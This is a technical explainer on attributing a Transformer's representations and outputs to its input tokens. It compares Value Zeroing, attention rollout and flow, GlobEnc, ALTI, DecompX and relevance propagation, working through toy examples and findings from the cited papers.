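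Leaving the residual in place avoids crediting [MASK] with context that it took in at earlier layers. But the scores then can't show how much of the new representation comes from context, which the context-mixing ratio is meant to measure. Normalizing the rows removes any remaining information about this, because each row would be the same if every distance in the layer were a thousand times smaller.

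The rest of the difference comes from the choice of distance. Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between the two outputs, would be 0.8 for "pictures", 0.14 for the full stop and 0.1 for [MASK]. The shares would be 77, 13 and 10 percent, the same as for norms without the residual. Cosine distance raises the share of "pictures" from 77 to 97 percent because, for small angles, it grows roughly with the square of the angle, so a token that turns the output twice as far gets about four times the score. Cosine distance is also unaffected by changes in length. The vector that [MASK] adds points in nearly the same direction as the output, so removing it mainly shortens the output, and the cosine distance for [MASK] is only about a tenth of that for the full stop.

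In BERT, the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance probably affects the tokens' shares more than their ranking. Each layer ends with normalization, which gives the outputs similar lengths. For two vectors of equal length $r$, the squared Euclidean distance is $2r^2$ times the cosine distance, so both measures rank tokens identically. Decoders that normalize at the input of each block don't guarantee similar output lengths, so their rankings can depend on the distance measure. Inseq offers both measures and uses cosine by default.

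### Why the token stays in place

Value Zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and keeps the original attention weights, so it removes only what the token passes to other positions through those weights. Deleting the token would change the attention pattern that the score is meant to explain, because softmax would redistribute the token's weight among the others. Replacing the token's input vector would also alter the weights, because it would change the token's query and key.

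In the toy layer, blocking [MASK] from attending to the full stop would raise the weight on "pictures" from 0.2 to 0.67 and change the output to (2.67, 2.33). The cosine distance from the original output would be 0.092, compared with 0.057 for blocking "pictures" in the same way. The full stop adds almost nothing to the sum, but it would rank as the most influential token because blocking it raises the weight on "pictures".

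This kind of blocking is called attention knockout. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes implementing it by adding minus infinity to the softmax inputs of the chosen pairs, which renormalizes the remaining weights. The release notes of Inseq's *v0.6.0* describe Value Zeroing as equivalent in effect to attention knockout. This is true only if the knockout sets a weight to zero after softmax and leaves the others unchanged. With renormalization, the two methods can rank tokens in the opposite order, as they do here.

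*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proves a related result for a simple attention head that combines concepts instead of words. A concept whose input vector is zero contributes no value but keeps a positive attention weight, while the other concepts' weights all change by the same factor. Zeroing an input therefore differs from deleting it and from zeroing only its value.

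The distinction matters most for attention sinks, tokens that receive heavy attention but carry little content. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tested both interventions on a small trained model whose sink had a value vector about 125 times smaller than an ordinary token's. Zeroing that vector left the model's error practically unchanged, at 0.0187. Redirecting the sink's attention to other tokens disrupted some of the model's answers, and replacing the sink's value vector with an ordinary token's raised the error to 0.50. Value Zeroing would give this sink a score near zero, which correctly reflects how little content it passes on but misses that the model needs it to keep attention weight away from other tokens.

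### One sentence, layer by layer

RoBERTa's full score matrices for the sentence "Either you win the game or you [MASK] the game" show different patterns across layers. In the first two layers, the highest scores lie close to the diagonal, which means that tokens mainly take in information from their immediate neighbours. "Either" and "or" also exchange information in these layers, although they are far apart. In layers 4 to 7, matching words in the two halves of the sentence mix, with "you" paired with "you", "win" with [MASK], "the" with "the" and "game" with "game". In layers 9 to 11, the columns for "win" and "or" have high scores because many tokens draw on them. In the last layer, only the diagonal has high scores.

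The pairing of "win" with the gap is reasonable, since the missing word is presumably "lose". The columns are harder to interpret, because by layer 9 the vector at "or" may hold information from both halves of the sentence. The diagonal in the last layer shows that each token's own value vector changes its output more than the other tokens' vectors do, which doesn't necessarily mean that little mixing happens there. The example is also only one sentence, and its structure is particularly tidy.

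### Whether zero is a neutral replacement

Zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a trained network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about setting the output of whole components to zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that doing so typically puts a network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, unless the training included dropping layers at random. Value Zeroing changes less, since it removes one token's value vector in one layer and discards the result after measuring it. But if a token has nearly all the weight in a head, zeroing its value vector removes nearly all of that head's output for the target.

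A subtler problem is that value vectors can share a common part. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zeroing an attention head removes both its average output and the part specific to the input, while replacing the output with its average removes only the specific part. The same applies to value vectors. In BERT, for example, every token's value includes the bias $b_V$. Because a head's attention weights add up to one, the bias adds the same vector to the attention output for every input. Zeroing token $j$'s value vector still removes a fraction $\alpha_{ij}$ of that bias, so a token with a large weight gets credit for something that any other token would have supplied.

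Replacing the value vector with an average one avoids this. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image-generating models, uses zeros, the mean over tokens, and blends of the original with the mean. In the toy layer, the mean of the three transformed value vectors is (1.4, 0.33). Substituting it for each token's vector in turn gives "pictures" and the full stop about 48 percent each. The full stop's score rises because its own vector is so short that putting an average one in its place, with a weight of 0.7, changes the output a great deal. This score measures how a token differs from an average one, while Value Zeroing measures what the token added. Zero seems the better reference for context mixing, since BERT limits the influence of punctuation and common words by giving them short vectors.

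A short value vector can still matter, however. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) examines the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, which acts as an attention sink. Its value vector is short and tends to point away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the others average about 0.2 with each other. Gradually shrinking the first token's vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 steadily raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Zeroing the sink therefore harms this model, unlike the small one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that the sink counteracts a drift caused by many small attention weights on other tokens. The experiment changed 29 layers together and let the effects accumulate, so it doesn't show what Value Zeroing score the sink would get in any single layer.

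### Opposing tokens and redundant tokens

As the sink also illustrates, a distance is never negative, so it can't show the direction of a token's effect. If another token had subtracted 0.8 from the first coordinate of the toy output, zeroing that token's value vector would give a distance of 0.037, which doesn't show that the token counteracted "pictures". In a sentence that tests number agreement, "pictures" could push the representation of [MASK] towards a plural verb and "Martha" could push it towards a singular one, yet both would count as contributors.

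Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose a score that does have a sign. For one head with output $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, the contribution weight of token $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}f(x_j)}{\|o_i\|^2}$$

A token's contribution weight is positive if its vector reinforces the output and negative if it opposes it, and the weights add up to one without normalization. In the toy layer they are 84 percent for "pictures", 15 percent for the full stop and 1 percent for [MASK]. The score covers only the attention output, not the residual connection or the feed-forward network. It is also zero for a vector at right angles to $o_i$, although removing that vector would change the output's direction, which is all that cosine distance measures. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared their score with attention weights and norms, but not with Value Zeroing.

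Value Zeroing can also understate the effect of redundant tokens, because it removes only one at a time. Suppose two tokens each added (0.4, 0) to the toy output, in place of the (0.8, 0) from "pictures". Zeroing either one gives a distance of 0.014, but zeroing both gives 0.062, more than twice the sum of the separate distances. The feed-forward network can hide their effect altogether. If an entry would be 1 without the two tokens and each subtracts 3, the network sets the entry to zero whether one or both are present. Removing either token alone changes nothing, so neither token's score reflects its role in suppressing the entry.

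One remedy is to zero related tokens together. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that transcribe French speech. A spoken word in its data covers 19 vectors on average, so the paper zeroes all of a word's value vectors at once. This requires knowing in advance which tokens belong together, which is easy for the frames of one word but harder for words scattered through a text.

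*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) applied ordinary Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token at a time, to biographies in which two to six words each reveal the person's gender. It scored how much each of these cues contributed to a later pronoun. The earliest cue generally contributed most in BERT, starting in the middle layers, while the last generally contributed most in GPT-2. Replacing names with "he" or "she" preserved this pattern. Redundancy therefore didn't flatten the scores, probably because removing one of several similar vectors still changes their sum. But the last "he" in GPT-2 may have absorbed information from the earlier cues, so its high score may partly reflect their contribution.

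Amirzadeh and colleagues used value patching to check whether these contributions also affected the prediction. This method replaces a value vector with one from an altered text and measures the change in the model's output.

### Use in a speech translation model

By 2025 researchers were applying Value Zeroing to much larger decoders. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter language model that transcribes speech and then translates it with both the recording and the transcript in its input. The recording is supposed to help the model correct transcription errors and take account of emphasis. They summed the scores of all the speech tokens and averaged the sums across translated words and layers. The speech tokens received only 2.3 percent of the total. After training in which a quarter of the samples had partly wrong transcripts,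 their share rose to 5.1 percent.

The figure may be low partly because the recording supplies up to 25 tokens per second, and neighbouring tokens probably overlap in content. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either percentage, because the same bias should affect both. A test that doesn't depend on Value Zeroing gave consistent results. When Romero-Díaz and colleagues corrupted the transcripts, the first model's translations deteriorated almost as fast as they did without access to the recording. The retrained model's translations deteriorated much more slowly, even with up to 30 percent of the words corrupted.

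## Combining layer scores into one score per input token

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and it was right 96 percent of the time. In one sentence, which starts with "the article on" and ends with "large systems", changing "article" to "articles" reversed the prediction, so the model depended on that word. But above the third layer, the attention weights of the token that feeds the classifier were almost uniform. By that stage every position holds a mixture of information from different words, so tracing the prediction back to the input requires combining the scores from all the layers below.

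Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of combining layer scores, attention rollout and attention flow. Both treat the model as a network of routes, each of which starts at an input token and passes through one position in each layer until it reaches the target. The attention weights determine the strength of each step. The two methods differ in how they turn these strengths into a score.

### Attention rollout

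Rollout starts with $A^\ell$, the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. If attention simply averaged the old representations $X$, adding the residual connection would give $X + A^\ell X = (A^\ell + I)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Dividing by two makes each row add up to one again:

$$\hat{A}^\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A^\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

The whole-model scores are the product of these matrices:

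$$R = \hat{A}^L\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in the final representation of token $i$. Multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along each route between the two tokens, then adds up the products over all routes.

Attention rollout would be exact if layers only averaged vectors in the stated proportions. But layers also transform the vectors, and rollout's fixed share of one half for the residual connection is a guess. It gives other tokens a much larger share than Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT. This error compounds with depth. Under rollout's assumption, the residual connections alone preserve only $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02 percent, of a token's starting vector after 12 layers.

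### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices $\hat{A}^\ell$ but treats each weight as a capacity. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow from it to the target without exceeding any capacity, where the flow into each intermediate position must equal the flow out. A single route can carry only as much as the smallest capacity along it. Adding up these limits over all routes can overestimate the score, because routes that share a step also share its capacity.

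A model with two tokens and two layers is enough to make the methods disagree. Suppose the matrices, with the residual already included, are

$$\hat{A}^1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.10 & 0.90\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.60 & 0.40\\ 0.20 & 0.80\end{pmatrix}$$

Rows are targets and columns are sources. The first output position can receive information from each token by two routes:

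| Route to the first output position | Weights of the two steps | Product (rollout) | Smaller weight (flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 through position 1 | 0.75, 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Token 1 through position 2 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Token 2 through position 1 | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Token 2 through position 2 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.49 and token 2 a score of 0.51. The two routes from each token share no step here, so their flows add up to 0.70 for token 1 and 0.65 for token 2, which reverses the order. Token 1's main route has two fairly strong steps, and multiplying them gives a value 0.15 lower than taking the smaller one. Token 2's main route has one step of 0.90, so multiplying gives almost the same value as taking the smaller step.

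In this example, the weight of one half given to the residual connection affects the result more than the choice of method does. Removing it from both matrices leaves raw attention weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for position 1 in the first layer, 0.2 and 0.8 for position 2, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the output. Multiplying the matrices of raw weights gives token 1 a score of only 0.26.

The flow scores add up to 1.35, more than the 0.60 + 0.40 = 1 that the output position can receive, because the method computes each token's flow as if the other tokens sent nothing. Rollout estimates how much a token sends if every position passes on exactly what it holds, in fixed proportions, while flow estimates the most the token could send. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout produced more concentrated scores, while flow spread them over a set of tokens. They suspected that flow may be better despite being less strict,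 since rollout's strictness is of little use when its assumptions are so rough. In one of their examples, "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", BERT must fill the mask with "his" or "her", and only flow matched the model's prediction. Both methods matched it in another sentence, so these examples are weak evidence that flow is better.

Flow takes much more computation than rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say that computation grows as $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. (The figure for rollout fits a single target, since multiplying two full matrices takes about $n^3$ operations.) Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) timed both methods on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in prompts of at most a few hundred tokens. Rollout took 0.1 milliseconds per prompt and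 flow took about 73 seconds, though a better solver could reduce flow's time.

### Why decoders favour early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema worked with encoders. They warned that both methods would be biased towards the first tokens of a text in a decoder, where no position can attend to a later one, and advised first correcting for the number of positions each token can reach.

Counting routes shows the bias. In a decoder, a route can only stay at the same position or move towards the end of the text. Jin and colleagues calculate that in a model with 28 layers, the token just before the target has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 positions before it has about $3\times10^{27}$. If all the weights were equal, rollout scores would be proportional to these numbers. Flow scores would grow only in proportion to the distance, but would still rank the earliest token first.

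Real weights are not equal, because each row has to add up to one, but the bias remains. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, for attention-only layers, every token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as depth increases, regardless of the text.

Jin and colleagues measured how strongly attention flow and rollout favor earlier tokens, scoring 12 tokens in each prompt. In three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. In a Llama model, the correlation between a token's attention flow score and its closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55. For rollout, the same correlation ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across all the models.

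The result for Qwen3 arises because a token at position $s$ can reach the answer only through positions from $s$ onwards, so its flow can't exceed the sum of the top layer's weights on those positions. That sum never decreases as $s$ moves towards the start of the text. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow exactly equalled this sum, so the other 27 layers made no difference to it.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extends flow to decoders and requires a correction of the kind Abnar and Zuidema had asked for, so that every token gets the same score when all weights are equal. Dividing each flow by the number of positions from the token to the target would achieve this. But where the flow is only a running total of top-layer weights, dividing it gives a running average of those weights, which still doesn't depend on the lower layers.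 Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected methods, so how much a correction helps in practice is an open question.

Part of the trouble with rollout comes from the fixed half. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced it with a share $\lambda_\ell$ for the attention block that they measured in each layer. If $X^{\ell-1}$ is the old set of representations, $U^\ell$ is what attention adds and $X^\ell = X^{\ell-1} + U^\ell$ is the result, then

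$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\|X^\ell\| + \|U^\ell\| - \|X^{\ell-1}\|}{2\,\|X^\ell\|}$$

The layer's matrix becomes $(1-\lambda_\ell)I + \lambda_\ell A^\ell$. A smaller $\lambda_\ell$ keeps more of each representation at its own position. This shifts the scores towards recent tokens and partly offsets the bias towards tokens at the start of the input.

They tested this on ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters and compared the average score at each position with a profile of influence measured from gradients. The distance between two profiles was 0 if they were identical and 1 if all the influence had to move from one end of the text to the other to make them match. The distance averaged 0.62 without the residual, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured shares. In the two models whose profiles the paper shows, influence was highest at the beginning and end of the text. The comparison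 averages over a thousand texts per model and dataset and deliberately removes most of the effect of content, so it shows that rollout can get positions right on average but doesn't test whether it picks out the right word in a particular sentence.

Jin and colleagues drop the sum over routes altogether. Their score, RIFT, treats the inverse of each weight as a resistance, adds up the resistances along a route and keeps only the best route:

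$$\mathrm{RIFT}(j) = \Big(\min_{\text{routes from } j}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{\hat{a}_\ell}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $\hat{a}_\ell$ is the weight of the route's step in layer $\ell$. In the two-token example, the best route from token 1 has a resistance of 1/0.75 + 1/0.60 = 3.0 and the best from token 2 has 1/0.90 + 1/0.40 = 3.6, so token 1 ranks first. With equal weights, all tokens would score the same, however many routes they have. RIFT also predicted the effect of replacing a token far better than rollout or flow did. In 94 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the dataset, the best route from the word that contained the answer stayed at that word's position, moved once to the target, and stayed there. Such a route suits tasks where the model copies a word from its context, as it did in all of these. A single route may be less suitable when the model works out agreement or meaning through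 intermediate words.

### GlobEnc and ALTI

Rollout needs only a matrix of non-negative scores for each layer, and these scores don't have to be attention weights. Two methods from 2022 multiply vector-based scores across layers instead. Since these scores already include the actual residual, neither method needs the fixed weight of one half that rollout gives the residual connection.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, used the norm-based decomposition of the attention block and extended it towards the end of the layer. Writing $\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}$ for token $j$'s part of the attention block's output, they carried it over the second residual connection and through the second layer normalization:

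$$\tilde x_{i\leftarrow j} \approx \frac{\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j} - m(\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s(\tilde z_i^{+})}\odot\gamma$$

Here $\tilde z_i^{+}$ is the full input to the normalization, including the output of the feed-forward network. The network therefore affects the divisor, but GlobEnc otherwise leaves it out. The layer score is the norm of $\tilde x_{i\leftarrow j}$.

With norms and the residual but no normalization, rollout agreed well with gradient-based scores. Adding only the first normalization, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in 2021, destroyed the agreement, while adding both made it slightly better than with neither. Modarressi and colleagues traced this to the learned vectors $\gamma$. Each contains a few extreme values, and those of the two normalizations are strongly negatively correlated. Scores computed with only the first normalization therefore include a distortion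 that the second undoes. Including more of a layer's components does not guarantee a more accurate score, since components can offset each other.

GlobEnc still measures each contribution by its length. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, give two reasons not to. First, a Transformer's representations point in nearly the same direction, so two random ones have a cosine similarity close to 1, while the vectors that tokens contribute to them point in much more varied directions, especially in the first layers. Two contributions of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how much they move the result toward its final value. Second, a few entries of the vectors have disproportionately large values, and these dominate the Euclidean norm because it squares every entry.

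Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), instead asks how close each contribution is to the total. Let $y_i$ be the output of the attention block after the first normalization and $T_i(x_j)$ the part that comes from token $j$. The distance between them is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences entry by entry:

$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1$$

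A contribution counts only if it is closer to the output than a vector of zeros would be:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

ALTI then multiplies the matrices $C^\ell$ of these scores, as rollout does.

In the toy layer, all contributions have the same sign as the total, and ALTI gives the same shares as norms with the residual: 26 percent for "pictures", 5 percent for the full stop and 69 percent for [MASK]. The methods differ when contributions conflict. Suppose "Martha" also took part and added (−0.8, 0), which cancels the (0.8, 0) from "pictures". Norms would give each of the two words 21 percent. ALTI would give both of them zero, leaving 94 percent for [MASK] and 6 percent for the full stop. Because the two contributions cancel, zero is defensible as a description of what the output contains. But removing either word would change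 the output, so zero poorly describes how the output depends on them, and Value Zeroing would give both a high score.

Both of Ferrando and colleagues' changes seem to help. In their faithfulness tests, closeness to the output did much better than norms, and Manhattan distance did slightly better than Euclidean distance in nearly every setting. They also tried adding the second normalization, which made a negligible difference to ALTI, unlike in GlobEnc. A plausible explanation is that the extreme values of $\gamma$, which cause the problem in GlobEnc, have less weight in a Manhattan distance.

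Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether ALTI gives stable results. They took ten versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and trained each to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. They reasoned that models that behave the same should get the same explanations. For each pair of models, they took the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens under each model and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. They also calculated the rank correlation over all tokens. On both measures, ALTI's scores were more similar across the ten models than those of gradient-based methods.

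The test has two weaknesses. First, ten models that give the same answers may have learned to rely on different words, in which case a faithful method should give different scores. Second, a method can be stable because it ignores the model. Attention flow would have passed almost perfectly, since it ranked tokens in the order they appeared in nearly every Qwen3 prompt. ALTI's stability is reassuring mainly because ALTI also did well on tests of faithfulness.

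ALTI stops at the final representation, before the classifier, so its scores can't show whether a word pushed the model's prediction towards "positive" or "negative".

### Generalized Attention Flow and the Shapley claim

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) connects flow to a particular output by changing the capacities. Besides the attention weights, it uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each weight, or the weight multiplied by that gradient. For both gradient-based versions, it sets negative values to zero and averages over heads. The version with the product worked best, performing well on most of the paper's classification datasets, though not on Yelp reviews.

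They also compute one flow for all the tokens together instead of one per token. This removes the double counting, but the token scores are no longer unique. In the two-token example, the maximum joint flow to the first output position is 1. Token 1 can supply anything from 0.35 to 0.70 of this, with token 2 supplying the rest, so the scores depend on which maximum flow the algorithm finds. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same network in two equivalent ways, with the flow running in opposite directions, the total was the same but the token scores differed in every sentence they tried.

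Their remedy is a logarithmic barrier. If $f_e$ is the flow through connection $e$ and $u_e$ its capacity, they maximise the total flow plus

$$\mu \sum_e \big(\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big)$$

for a small positive $\mu$. The extra term falls towards minus infinity when a connection is empty or full, so the solution stays away from both extremes, and there is only one. In the example it gives token 1 about 0.51 and token 2 about 0.49. For a ten-word sentence the method took 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 for rollout, and the cost rises with length.

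A unique solution matters to Azarkhalili and Libbrecht because of a claim that attention flows are Shapley values. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the players join one at a time, each player's share is the average, over all possible orders, of what that player adds on joining. This is the only rule that meets certain fairness conditions. For example, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow meets these conditions if the players are all in one layer and the payoff is the total flow. Their proof assumes that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow from the others.

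Metzger and colleagues pointed out that this assumption fails because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in higher layers. In the two-token example, token 1 alone can send 0.70, token 2 alone can send 0.65, and both together can send 1. Token 1 therefore adds 0.70 if it joins first but only 0.35 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.525, and token 2's is 0.475. Neither the separate flows (0.70 and 0.65) nor the barrier solution matches these values.

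Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, and Metzger and colleagues, each give a correct version of the claim by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. Under that definition, no member's contribution depends on which others are in the group, so every score is automatically a Shapley value. Metzger and colleagues call this correspondence trivial. It would also hold for random numbers, or for rollout scores, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued could never be Shapley values. The barrier solves a real problem by making the scores unique, but calling them Shapley values adds no evidence that they describe the model.

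### What one number per pair leaves out

Rollout, flow, GlobEnc and ALTI all reduce each layer to one non-negative number for every pair of tokens before combining the layers. This discards the direction of each contribution, which is a vector. Modarressi and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper on DecompX that no later step can recover the lost information.

Suppose that after the first layer, position A holds (1, 3) and position B holds (−1, 3). Token 1 supplied the first coordinate of each and token 2 the second. In the second layer the target takes half of A and half of B:

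$$\tfrac12(1,3) + \tfrac12(-1,3) = (0,3)$$

Token 1's two contributions cancel, so the output comes entirely from token 2. But both norms and ALTI give token 1 a 25 percent share at each position in the first layer, and A and B have equal shares in the second. Multiplying the layer scores gives token 1 a score of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, because the shares add up even though the contributions cancel. ALTI would account for the cancellation if it happened within one layer, but here it appears only when the two layers are combined.

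Ignoring the direction of vectors can also make a score too low. A rollout-style product assumes that a position passes on its contents in the same proportions as it holds them. If the value matrix of the second layer kept only the first coordinate, everything that A passed on would come from token 1, but token 1's share in the product would still be only 25 percent. A head that picks out grammatical number would work in much the same way. "Pictures" might contribute only a little to the length of the vector at "Martha", but that contribution could be all that the head carries to the verb.

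Multiplying the layer scores together introduces an error that more accurate layer scores can't fix. DecompX avoids this error by carrying each token's vector through all the layers and converting it to a number only at the end.

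## Following each token's contribution to the model's output

DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the right answer in the last example. It carries token 1's vectors from positions A and B into the second layer, where they cancel, so token 1 gets a score of zero.

### One vector per input token

DecompX writes each representation as a sum of vectors, one for each of the $N$ input tokens:

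$$x_i^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i\leftarrow k}^\ell$$

At the input, all of $x_i$ belongs to token $i$. Attention then mixes the parts with the same weights and matrices that it applies to whole representations. Before biases, token $k$'s part of the attention output for position $i$ is

$$a_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, x_{j\leftarrow k}^\ell\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

The sum over $j$ collects what token $k$ has already contributed to every position. If the vector at "Martha" holds information from "pictures" and [MASK] attends to "Martha", DecompX credits that information to "pictures". DecompX splits the residual connections and normalization as Kobayashi and colleagues did, holding the normalization's divisor fixed.

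The learned bias vectors belong to no token, but without them the parts would not add up to the model's output. DecompX gives token $k$ a fraction $\omega_k$ of each bias $b$:

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b\cdot z_k|}{\sum_m |b\cdot z_m|}$$

Here $z_k$ is token $k$'s part before the layer adds the bias. Suppose two tokens have the parts (3, 0) and (1, 5), and the bias is (2, 0). Their dot products with the bias are 6 and 2, so the tokens receive (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) of it. If the first token's part were (−3, 0), it would still receive (1.5, 0), although its part would then point in the opposite direction to the bias.

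This rule for handling biases is a convention that Modarressi and colleagues chose after preliminary experiments. In one of their examples, leaving the biases out did not affect the tokens' ranking but changed which ones counted for and against the prediction. The sign of a small score may therefore depend on how the method treats biases.

After the last layer, a classifier built on BERT uses a small network to turn one final representation into a logit for each class, a raw score that softmax later converts into a probability. DecompX carries each token's part of that representation through this network too, so each token gets one signed number per class, and the numbers for a class add up to its logit. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GlobEnc and ALTI gave high scores to the words "or bolted". DecompX showed that these words mattered for the class "contradiction"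 and hardly at all for "entailment", which the model had predicted.

### A straight line in place of the activation function

DecompX divides the output of an activation function $\phi$, in the feed-forward network or the classifier, among the tokens by replacing the function with a straight line for each entry. The line passes through the origin and the point $(x, \phi(x))$, where $x$ is the entry's total input, so its slope is $\phi(x)/x$. DecompX multiplies each token's part of the input by this slope. Kobayashi and colleagues obtained the same factor with Integrated Gradients.

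A unit that sets negative numbers to zero (a ReLU) shows what the line keeps and what it loses:

| Input from token A | Input from token B | Total input | Output | Slope | DecompX's split | Output without A | Output without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 and −2 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 4 |

In both rows, the parts add up exactly to the output. For an input of 3, the split correctly predicts that removing token B raises the output by 2, but it overstates the effect of token A, since removing A lowers the output by 3, not 5. For an input of −1, both tokens get zero, although removing token B would raise the output to 4. The line matches the function at one point and doesn't account for its bend, so it can't show that token B is keeping the unit switched off.

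BERT's smoother function, GELU, reduces this problem only slightly. The line from the origin to GELU's value at −1 has a slope of about 0.16, so the tokens would get 0.63 and −0.79, but removing token B would raise the output by about 4.2.

Modarressi and colleagues describe their scores as the exact positive or negative effect of each token. The scores are exact in that they add up to the logit, but they don't necessarily predict the effect of removing a token.

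DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, as do Norms, ALTI and Value Zeroing, so a token gets no credit for influencing where the model attends. Suppose the word "who" in a question makes a model attend to a person's name. The name gets credit for what its value vector contributes, but "who" gets none for directing attention there, even if changing it to "when" would change the answer.

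DecompX still did better than GlobEnc, ALTI and two gradient-based methods in the faithfulness tests in its own paper. The approximations may therefore cause less error across a whole model than they can in a single unit.

Tracking each token's contribution separately takes a lot of memory. A 512-token text needs 512 vectors at each of its 512 positions, which in BERT-base is about 200 million numbers per layer, and four times as many inside the feed-forward network. Modarressi and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa but did not have the resources to evaluate GPT-2.

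### Working backwards from the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), first developed for image classifiers, starts with the logit and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The amount that arrives at a neuron (one entry of a vector) is that neuron's relevance. Under the conservation rule, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores should add up to the logit.

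In a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of $z_j$, prevents division by zero. An activation function has one input and one output, so the input receives all of the output's relevance. In the ReLU example with a total input of 3, the input receives a relevance of 3, which splits in the proportions 5/3 and −2/3 and again gives 5 and −2.

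The results agree because fixing the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the slopes turns the network into a chain of linear steps, and multiplying these steps together gives the same result whether you start from the input or the output. A version of LRP that fixes the same quantities as DecompX therefore differs from it only in how it treats biases, which absorb some of the relevance in LRP.

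The memory and computation a method needs depend on whether it works forward or backward through the model. A backward pass needs only one number per entry of each representation, and it scores all the tokens for one output. LRP therefore needs another backward pass for each further output, such as each word of a generated answer. DecompX works forward, which takes far more memory but explains every class and every final representation in one pass.

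Applying LRP to a Transformer requires rules for attention, where the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads and stopped before reaching the input tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined it with rollout. They compute the relevance $R^\ell$ of every attention weight in layer $\ell$ and multiply it by the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that weight. They then keep the positive results, average them over heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

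$$\bar{A}^\ell = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^\ell \odot R^\ell\big)^+$$

Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the token scores. Unlike rollout scores, these scores depend on the class, but they leave out evidence against that class. They also lose the direction of the vectors, as every rollout-style product does.

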